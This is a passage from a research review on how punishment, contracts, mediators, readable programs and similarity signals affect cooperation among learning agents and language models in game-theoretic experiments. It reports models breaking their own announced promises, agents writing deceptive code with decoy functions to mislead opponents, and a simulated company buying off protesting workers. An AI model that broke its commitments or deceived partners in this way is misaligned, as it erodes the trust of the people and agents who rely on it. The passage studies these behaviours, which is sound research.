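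In the terms of the deterrence condition, the agents learned *d* while the programmer supplied *q*. Their partners then learned to avoid being punished. This design is workable if developers want agents to enforce cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect self-interested agents to start punishing on their own. The formula also punishes stubborn defectors less and less, so an agent that understood it might be able to keep defecting until the punishment faded. Tang and colleagues did not test such an opponent.

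### Contracts and paid commitments

Learning agents that can sign contracts don't need to learn to punish. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and co-authors (2024) let agents agree to binding transfers of reward before playing. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. They also trained agents with contracts in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

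This seems to conflict with the finding that agents may all reject a contract and go on defecting. The order of moves explains the difference. If one agent proposes a contract and the other then answers, the second will accept anything better than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. The proposer therefore has no reason to settle for defection, but it does have a reason to ask for almost all the gain from cooperation. In the shared dilemma, it could demand a payment of nearly 1 in return for mutual cooperation, leaving itself with almost 3 and its partner with just over 1.

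Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether a habit of making such agreements could spread through a population in which players copy whoever does well. In a 2013 model by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, a player pays to propose a commitment, and a partner who accepts and then defects owes compensation. In the shared dilemma, compensation above 1 deters cheating, as in a contract, and arranging the commitment must cost less than the 1 that each player gains from cooperation. A player who cooperates whenever someone else proposes, but never pays to propose, does better still, which is another form of second-order free-riding. Han and co-authors found that players cooperated more when they shared the cost of arranging the commitment.

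Without compensation or any other enforcement, commitment does little to secure cooperation in these models. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players leave the game for a modest payoff, even after committing. More players accepted commitments as a result, but most then left instead of cooperating. Cooperation fell almost to zero once players had to give up any payoff to make a commitment.

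An outside institution could restore cooperation by rewarding players who kept their commitments. When it rewarded only players who committed and then cooperated, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to make cooperation widespread, even though a defector gained 1 by cheating a cooperator. When it rewarded anyone who committed and did not defect, some players committed, left the game and collected the reward.

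## Language models that can talk and punish but cannot bind themselves

Researchers have tested language models in games where agents can announce what they will do or pay to punish each other, but nothing forces them to keep their word or to punish. When self-interested players face a dilemma only once, neither option should help them cooperate, but people often keep their promises and pay to punish anyway. Language models learn from what people write, so theory alone may not predict what they will do.

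### Announcing one action and choosing another

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once by three to five players. Each model received everyone's public announcements, including its own, and an instruction to maximize its payout, then made its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

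Many of these departures harmed nobody. In one game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and each player's own effort reduces its reward. A player that has announced an effort of 5 can drop to 2 without hurting the group if somebody else has announced 2. The models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would hurt it.

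The models differed sharply in how often they kept their promises in the two games, out of six, where defection is dominant. One is a public goods game in which each player contributes 0 to 5 tokens. In the other, diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke nearly every promise to contribute or to order the cheap dish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a little over half of its promises to contribute, while Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises to contribute.

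The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the explanations models gave when they broke their promises. About half never mentioned the announcement, ranging from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models were optimizing their payoffs without reflection rather than setting out to deceive. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so leaving out the announcement is weak evidence of why a model broke its promise.

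A bigger problem is that the models did not make these promises themselves. The experimenters assigned them so that every model would face the same choices, and there were no other agents to mislead. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. That is plausible, but a model might not treat a promise assigned in a prompt the same way as one it wrote itself.

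### Promises that models make themselves

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

How often the models broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in the game where payoffs depend on the group's lowest effort, while Llama did so 98.6% of the time in a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. Where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where somebody must volunteer to bear a cost for the group, as its plans had described only 4.5%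 of its deviations.

Agents sometimes broke their announcements by cooperating. In the restaurant game, groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each, the payoff from mutual defection. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs, but did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, almost the 3 available from cooperation.

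Honesty did not guarantee cooperation either. When Shi and colleagues placed one Claude agent among four GPT agents, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. As the agents learned to predict each other, their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

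Some models did much worse than others in mixed groups. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 in a group with four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 in a group with four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after reading everyone else's message. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

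That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when playing with copies of themselves that had announced the expensive one, so Llama may be more willing to cooperate in general. Its choices still varied with its partners, since the payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about a third of rounds among GPT agents and half of rounds among Claude agents. Whatever the cause, a firm can't assume that another developer's agent will use or interpret promises as its own does.

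### Fewer attacks when messages are public

Communication had a more encouraging effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking counted as defection. Agents didn't know how many periods there would be. Other versions added public messages, a third agent or an announcement that the game would last exactly ten periods. Each model played each version 20 times, and the table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

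| | Basic game | Public messages | Third agent | Known last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| **Gemini** | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75 | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| **Average** | 65 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

Public messages therefore made a large difference to two models and little or none to the other two. Both agents attacked in 27 of the 80 basic games, but in only 7 of the 80 games with messages. One-sided attacks did not become rarer, ending 25 of the basic games and 27 of the games with messages, so an agent that held back still risked being attacked.

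Reading each other's messages can't explain most of the drop, because agents could do so only from the second period on, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the version with messages came in the first. Agents wrote a message in every version, so the difference before the first choice was that the prompt described a public channel. Perhaps this made the game look like one about building trust, or perhaps agents avoided an attack that would contradict a pledge they were about to publish. Some agents later proposed sensible rules, such as giving one period's warning before any attack, but there was little left to prevent, since only one pair in the basic game and one in the version with messages fought after a peaceful first period.

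Chupilkin's result is compatible with the many broken promises because attacking is not dominant in an open-ended game. Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium in such a game, as it is under grim trigger, and talk can help agents settle on it. A one-shot public goods game has no cooperative equilibrium.

The effect of a known last period supports this explanation. Every version stopped after ten periods at most, but when agents knew this in advance, every game ended in an attack. Even Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game, did so. Three quarters of these attacks came in the first period, and many agents wrote out the backward induction that led them to attack. Chupilkin did not test whether messages can prevent attacks when agents know the last period.

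The experiments also differ in their prompts and in what they measured. Shi and colleagues told models to maximize their own payout and counted any departure from an announcement, including harmless ones. Chupilkin's basic prompt gave only the ranking of outcomes, and the study counted attacks. A model could easily break its announcements often in the first kind of experiment and rarely attack in the second.

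### Choosing to live with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which people could move between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, with no goal set in their prompts. Each round, every agent chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's project, which multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend 1 token to take 3 away from another member or to give another member 1.

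The first four models in the table are conventional, and the other five are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A free-rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Chose sanctions (%) | Average contribution | Free-riders (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 98.5 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
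| **GPT-4o** | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 58.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **o1-mini** | 28.0 | 5.4 | 69.3 | 0.60 |
| **o1-preview** | 47.6 | 9.2 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 42.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 100.0 | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 70.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 | 0.88 |

Reasoning models contributed less on average, and several of them often chose the group without sanctions. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that this group had no means of enforcing cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions and never free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and the others five times. The difference between the two kinds of model suggests that training to reason may reduce contributions, but there may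 be other causes.

The cooperative models hardly punished anyone. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. However, groups of conventional models contained no free-riders, so they had little reason to punish. Their behavior shows that they could cooperate without deterrence, but not what they would do if a determined free-rider joined them.

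When models write the rules, they seem to prefer that someone else do the punishing. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents deliberated about rules for their society. The agents proposed many penalties, but always left enforcement to an overseer or the simulation. They never proposed that agents give up their own resources to punish each other, although a separate process that evolved the rules did produce peer punishment. The deliberating agents' preference is reasonable, since an outside enforcer removes second-order free-riding, but it helps only where such an enforcer exists.

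### Punishing the wrong players

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had language models play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Punishment had raised people's contributions in most of the cities, but it lowered the models' final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20.

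At three of the six model sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. With the 14-billion-parameter model, each extra token an agent contributed brought it about 0.41 more punishment points. Each point took 3 tokens from its target, so the agent lost about 1.2 tokens in penalties for each token it contributed, on top of the 0.6 it lost by contributing. Revenge can't explain this, because agents that had received more punishment in one round were about as likely as others to punish in the next, and at two of the three sizes the pattern was already present in the first round.

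The largest model did aim its punishment at low contributors. For each token an agent withheld, it received about 0.25 more punishment points, which took away 0.75 tokens, slightly more than the 0.6 it gained by withholding. Free-riding was therefore slightly unprofitable, yet contributions in the final round averaged 7.5 tokens with punishment and 8.0 without. The agents apparently didn't adjust to a penalty that should have been large enough. Teo cautions that the pattern of punishment varied with model size and wording and needs replication. The software also entered zero for any punishment decision it couldn't read, so agents may have punished more than was recorded.

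Deterrence can thus fail among language models even if they are willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Punishers have to choose the right targets, and the targets have to recognize that their own choices led to the penalty. In the earlier experiments with learning algorithms, partners learned this connection over many rounds of training. A language model usually has only the history in its prompt to learn from.

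### A punishment that agents hardly used

Punishment worked better for one model in the donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs, never with the same partner twice. One agent in each pair could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its previous partner, and how that partner had behaved before that. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

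In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Adding this option raised average final wealth among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, which used it in 0.06% of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents used it in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents used it in 1.65%, and their results barely changed.

The Claude result may reflect successful deterrence or just luck. Without punishment, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, the two with the least generous first generations. Those generations gave away 44% and 47% of their units, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. A few generous starting strategies could therefore account for much of the improvement with punishment. Vallinder and Hughes would need more runs, or the same starting strategies with and without punishment, to separate the two explanations.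 Even without the punishment option, Claude agents could punish stingy players by giving them less, which required no extra units from the donor.

### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

In other experiments, researchers describe a penalty to a model and ask what a person would do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, had models play 10,000 people with realistic incomes, education and backgrounds. Each simulated person had a chance to commit a crime and was given one of six descriptions of the likely punishment. With Qwen2.5-72B and statistics from one developed country, crime rose sharply when they were told that people rarely got into trouble, and fell as the described punishment became harsher. At the fourth of the six levels, where serious consequences were described as likely, and above, none of the simulated people committed theft, assault or prostitution.

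This shows that the model responds to a described penalty in the expected direction. The descriptions changed the penalty's likelihood (*p*) and severity (*F*) together, so they don't show which of these two terms in the deterrence condition matters more. The model was also predicting how people would behave, and it may act differently as an agent pursuing its own task.

In a smaller simulation, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat play a company and its three workers. When new laws penalized one way of exploiting the workers, the company switched to another that the laws didn't yet cover. Without laws, the workers could punish the company by protesting or striking. The company tried eight times to break their unity, for example by offering bonuses to individuals, and after seven of these attempts fewer than two workers kept protesting. A group's threat is weak if its target can pay the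 members separately not to carry it out.

### What a game in a prompt can show

Experimenters can repeat these games cheaply and change one sentence at a time, so they can identify causes. Because Chupilkin changed only whether agents knew the last period, that knowledge must account for the extra attacks. But other details of wording can also affect the results. Teo changed only the name of the sanction and found that the 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens with the label "points" to 10.7 with "punishment". No label was consistently best across model sizes. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story and varied its payoffs for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the contrast between cooperation and defection largely remained. Large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than small effects within one model.

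Models have probably also read about these games in training. Vallinder and Hughes warn that a game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's, which would distort comparisons between them. Teo argues that the Qwen models recalled a typical response to the type of game instead of working out what to do from the details. The largest one cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests it should, but when the prompt announced the final round, it usually kept contributing as before. The newer models in Chupilkin's experiment did reason backwards from the end, although they too could have been repeating a textbook argument. An agent that defects in a game it recognizes might cooperate when the same incentives appear in an unfamiliar business negotiation, or the reverse.

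Newer models have come into use since all of these experiments, which limits the evidence on punishment most. The experiments on promises included models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but those on peer punishment used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series. A current model might choose its targets better than these did, or calculate more reliably that punishing them isn't worth it.

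## Language models with contracts, mediators and readable code

Language models often break promises that nobody enforces, and those tested so far have been poor at punishing defectors. Other experiments give them ways to bind themselves, such as contracts, mediators and programs that the other player can read. Each of these can in theory support cooperation in a dilemma played once, but a model also has to design a workable contract or program, recognize that it is worth accepting and act on it correctly.

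### The same models under five mechanisms

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, is the broadest comparison, testing each mechanism on the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts never named the games and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, to make textbook answers less likely. Gemini still identified the prisoner's dilemma in at least one response.

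Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, the models played two games in which defection is not dominant for everyone. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Naming 4 against a 5 earns 6, so players who reason carefully undercut each other down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can get 20 by keeping everything. If the first expects this, it won't invest, and each gets 4.

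Under repetition, models had a 0.8 probability of meeting the same partner again after each round. Under reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw records of up to three past rounds. A short record covered only the partner's own games, while a full record also covered the games of its earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. The table scales the payoffs in every game so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

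| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Reputation, full record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Reputation, short record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
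| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the highest average, but they did only slightly better than repetition in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the trust game. They were far ahead in the public goods game, where a contract can make only the free-rider pay, while withholding contributions also hurts the players who cooperated.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so the players only need to coordinate. The ranking of mechanisms was almost reversed. Models averaged 4.96 out of 5 points with short reputation records and 4.33 with contracts, compared with 3.67 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in particular failed to coordinate under contracts. When no player is tempted to defect, a contract may only add complexity that weak models misunderstand.

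### How the models wrote and chose their agreements

The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves. A model proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did. A model proposed a contract by attaching a whole-number payment to each action, which a player taking that action would receive from the others or pay to them. Each model then voted for all the proposals it approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

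In the shared dilemma, the smallest whole-number payment from a lone defector to the cooperator that makes cooperation dominant is 2. The defector then ends with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. A good mediator has to defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone.

Most proposals met these requirements. Of the proposed contracts, 81% in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game made cooperation weakly dominant, meaning that it was never worse than defecting and sometimes better. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the mediators proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but success rates were about 22% lower in the other two games. Voting made up for some of the bad designs, because a group needs only one good proposal. With two exceptions, every player approved at least one common proposal in 70–90% of cases.

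Mediation failed more often at the next step. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate to the winning mediator, even though delegating was usually in their interest. In the public goods game, one refusal is enough to stop a well-designed mediator from contributing on anyone's behalf, which probably explains much of mediation's low score there.

Payoffs also differed between models, which the averages don't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These two figures varied widely between the three runs, but they show that a contract can raise the total payoff while leaving one signatory worse off. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

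### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Four of the five mechanisms have a cooperative subgame-perfect equilibrium, and reputation with short records has a cooperative Nash equilibrium, but a model still has to find the cooperative equilibrium. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what has changed and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs. A mediator leaves the model one decision, whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history to predict the partner's next move, and guess how future partners will judge its own response.

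The models' explanations support this account. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. Models also did worse with full records than with short ones, although in theory a player needs the full record to tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

Models given these records also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Some of that gap may reflect a decline in cooperation over time, since partners lack a history only in the first round. Still, a good record evidently did little to increase cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. A longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, but with short records the models' share of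 the possible gain fell from 54% at a probability of 0.7 to 32% at 0.9. Under repetition the share showed no trend (86%, 77% and 84% at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). Cooperation under repetition may therefore come more from a familiar habit of reciprocating than from calculating future losses.

### What happens when successful models spread

Users tend to abandon agents that earn less. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more than the rest. After 1,000 steps, the average score had changed as follows.

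| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the other models lost their gains from it. With a mechanism, selection favored models that cooperated with each other. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff but finished second from last as the population changed around it. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the test for reputation, where partners change every round, so there are no fixed match-ups to compare.

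This is good evidence that cooperation under these mechanisms doesn't just come from a few weak, naive models, because selection would have eliminated such cooperation. But selection could only change the shares of six existing models, none of which was built to exploit a contract or mediator. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests against such agents to future work.

Tewolde also cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations, with only one or two for each kind of mechanism. The voting procedure may explain some of the success of contracts and mediators. Reputation may have worked less well because the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging each other's records. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the averages are much more reliable than the result of any single match-up. A mechanism that helps agents cooperate could also help them collude against outsiders.

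### Does a contract only replace the dilemma?

Once a signed contract makes cooperation dominant, a model that cooperates is just choosing the action with the higher payoff. One could object that the contract has replaced the dilemma with an easier game, so the model hasn't escaped a dilemma.

This is correct as a description of the final choice. A model's cooperation under an enforced contract is weak evidence that the model is trustworthy, and it doesn't show what the model would do if enforcement were unreliable. CoopEval's payments were certain, and a model that cooperates for the money should start defecting once enforcement becomes unlikely enough.

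But the models had to create the easier game themselves. They wrote the contracts, voted on them and signed them, and a single refusal would have left them in the original dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues count something as a cooperation mechanism only if it leaves players free to act as they would have in the original game and adds no payoff from outside. This rules out a subsidy for cooperators. The contracts met both conditions, so the agents' incentives to cooperate came from their own payoffs.

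This reply works because a player who signs alone loses nothing, since the contract then has no effect, whereas a player who cooperates alone in the dilemma loses by it. Contracts thus replace the problem of resisting temptation with that of designing and agreeing on a contract, which current models handle much better. The objection would also count against commitment in general, including the legal contracts people sign, because every commitment in Schelling's sense works by changing what somebody will later want to do.

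The objection does limit what CoopEval shows about enforcement, which the experimenters supplied without charging the agents for it. The results from repeated games are better evidence about agents without an enforcer. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition achieved most of what contracts did, so an enforcer added little there for two agents that expected to meet again, but it added a great deal in the group of three.

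### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Researchers studied contracts between language models before CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues mention two early workshop papers, one by Yocum and colleagues (2023) and *Get it cooperating* by Yan and colleagues (2024), which used "commitment devices" to make generative agents more cooperative.

The contracts in CoopEval only had to set payments for a few labelled actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied agreements that are easier to get wrong. Two copies of a model crossed a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching color to enter each one. One player had red chips and the other had blue, and each also had two green chips for neutral squares. A player that reached the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it had left.

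In the main version, players could not swap chips, but they could promise to spend their own chips on each other's later moves. Breaking a promise saved a chip worth 5 points, so the player who made it faced the same temptation as the follower in the turn-taking dilemma. On average, the six models did not keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

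Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a separate judge model turned the agreement into a machine-readable list of squares and who would pay for each. If both players accepted the list, the software made the payments. In a second, plain-language version, the negotiation served as the contract, and the judge reread it every turn to decide whether it covered a proposed move. In a third version, players agreed to transfer points if one of them reached the goal, and the software enforced this too.

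| | Share of maximum joint score | Both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.77 | 60% |
| **Payment for squares, in code** | 0.89 | 79% |
| **Payment for squares, in plain language** | 0.75 | 57% |
| **Transfer of points, in code** | 0.78 | 62% |

When players could swap chips on the spot, coded contracts for squares raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84. An immediate swap leaves no promise to break, so the small gain supports the idea that the contracts helped mainly by guaranteeing later transfers.

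Plain-language contracts did worst on the boards where cooperation mattered most, those where each player needed two of the other's chips. Both players finished in 46% of these games with plain-language contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with coded ones. The judge's misreadings don't seem to be the cause, since it wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, which was not quite enough, so the players had to arrange further payments along the way. With plain-language contracts, the models apparently treated the incomplete agreement as if it settled everything. They accepted 0.7 further payments per game, compared with 1.4 under coded contracts, and when they turned one down, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74%.

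Bargaining power also affected the results. On half the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Coded contracts for squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% on these boards and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Point transfers were much more lopsided, and on 39% of these boards only one player was promised any points. When players can see each other's positions and chips, promises are easier to check, but the stronger player could also see how dependent the other was and bargain for more. With GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net 12.9 points with this information and 5.1 without it.

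Most models played each board only once per contract type, always against a copy of themselves. None of the six was a leading model when the results appeared. The gap between code and plain-language contracts could shrink with models that interpret their own agreements more accurately.

### Programs that read each other

Players that can read each other's programs don't need a court to enforce cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand and write such programs. They first showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs when descriptive names and comments were missing, and for 84% when every name was scrambled. Models were less accurate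 on programs that used randomness.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs to play either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which taking a coin of the partner's color makes the partner lose 2 points. Each pair of agents played ten matches. Before each new match, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and write a new one that could read the opponent's current code during play. They told some agents only to maximize their score, and others to do so as cooperatively as possible. A third group could mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

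The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other agents did, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead. They did not score substantially more than their opponents, however. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy, so the prediction was visible in the code. The experiment shows that a model will try to deceive through code when told it may, but not whether models would do so unprompted or whether a more capable model would succeed.

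Cooperation in these games may owe more to repetition than to readable code. Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as they relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time and often resembled tit-for-tat. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among the three kinds of agent, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over the population. Readable code therefore did not reliably favor cooperative agents, at least as these models wrote it.

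In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs. Unlike the copy-checker, these programs could cooperate despite differences in their code. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, even though the model wrote each one separately. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the prompt recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so the programs might have cooperated just as often without comparing any code.

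In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently had models repeatedly revise a program in response to the opponent's code. They tested this method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, so the results don't show whether it would overcome a temptation to defect.

### Cooperating with a similar model

Two agents built on the same model may tend to make the same choice. If each knows this, it might cooperate because its own cooperation is evidence that the other will too. This is a reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory, but not under causal decision theory, where defection remains dominant because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

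Suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability *s* and will otherwise defect. In the shared dilemma, cooperating then yields 2*s* on average and defecting yields 1, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when *s* is above one half. If the agent instead expects its partner to make the opposite choice with probability 1 − *s*, defecting yields 3 − 2*s* on average and the threshold rises to three quarters.

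Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. In many of their explanations, the models treated the score as the probability of a matching choice, as in the calculation above. Their reasoning also remained selfish, as they often considered their own payoff throughout and almost never the group's total.

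The other three models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to 0% at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Kundu and colleagues also found that similarity did little to increase cooperation in the three-player public goods game, although the same calculation gives a threshold of one half there too.

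Surprisingly, it made little or no difference whether the similarity score came from tests of moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge or personality, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading a partner's reasoning, they consistently rated the partner as highly similar, and cooperation became more consistent.

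Kundu and colleagues rank similarity signals among the three most effective mechanisms tested so far, but cooperation based on an arbitrary number is easy to exploit. Even an accurate score only describes how an agent answered earlier questions, so the agent's owner could instruct it to defect in this game without changing those answers. A partner that trusted the score would then get a payoff of 0. Contracts and readable programs avoid this weakness because they respond to the agent's action or code, which would have to change for it to defect.

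## Threats and sanctions in open-ended simulations

In open-ended simulations, agents choose among dozens of actions over many turns and decide for themselves when to threaten, whom to report and whether to back down. Deployed agents will work in conditions more like these than like a game with two labelled moves. But the incentives are harder to see in these simulations, and researchers can easily mistake an effect of the scoring rules for a trait of the agents.

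### Nuclear threats that rarely worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, with protests and conventional war in between. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

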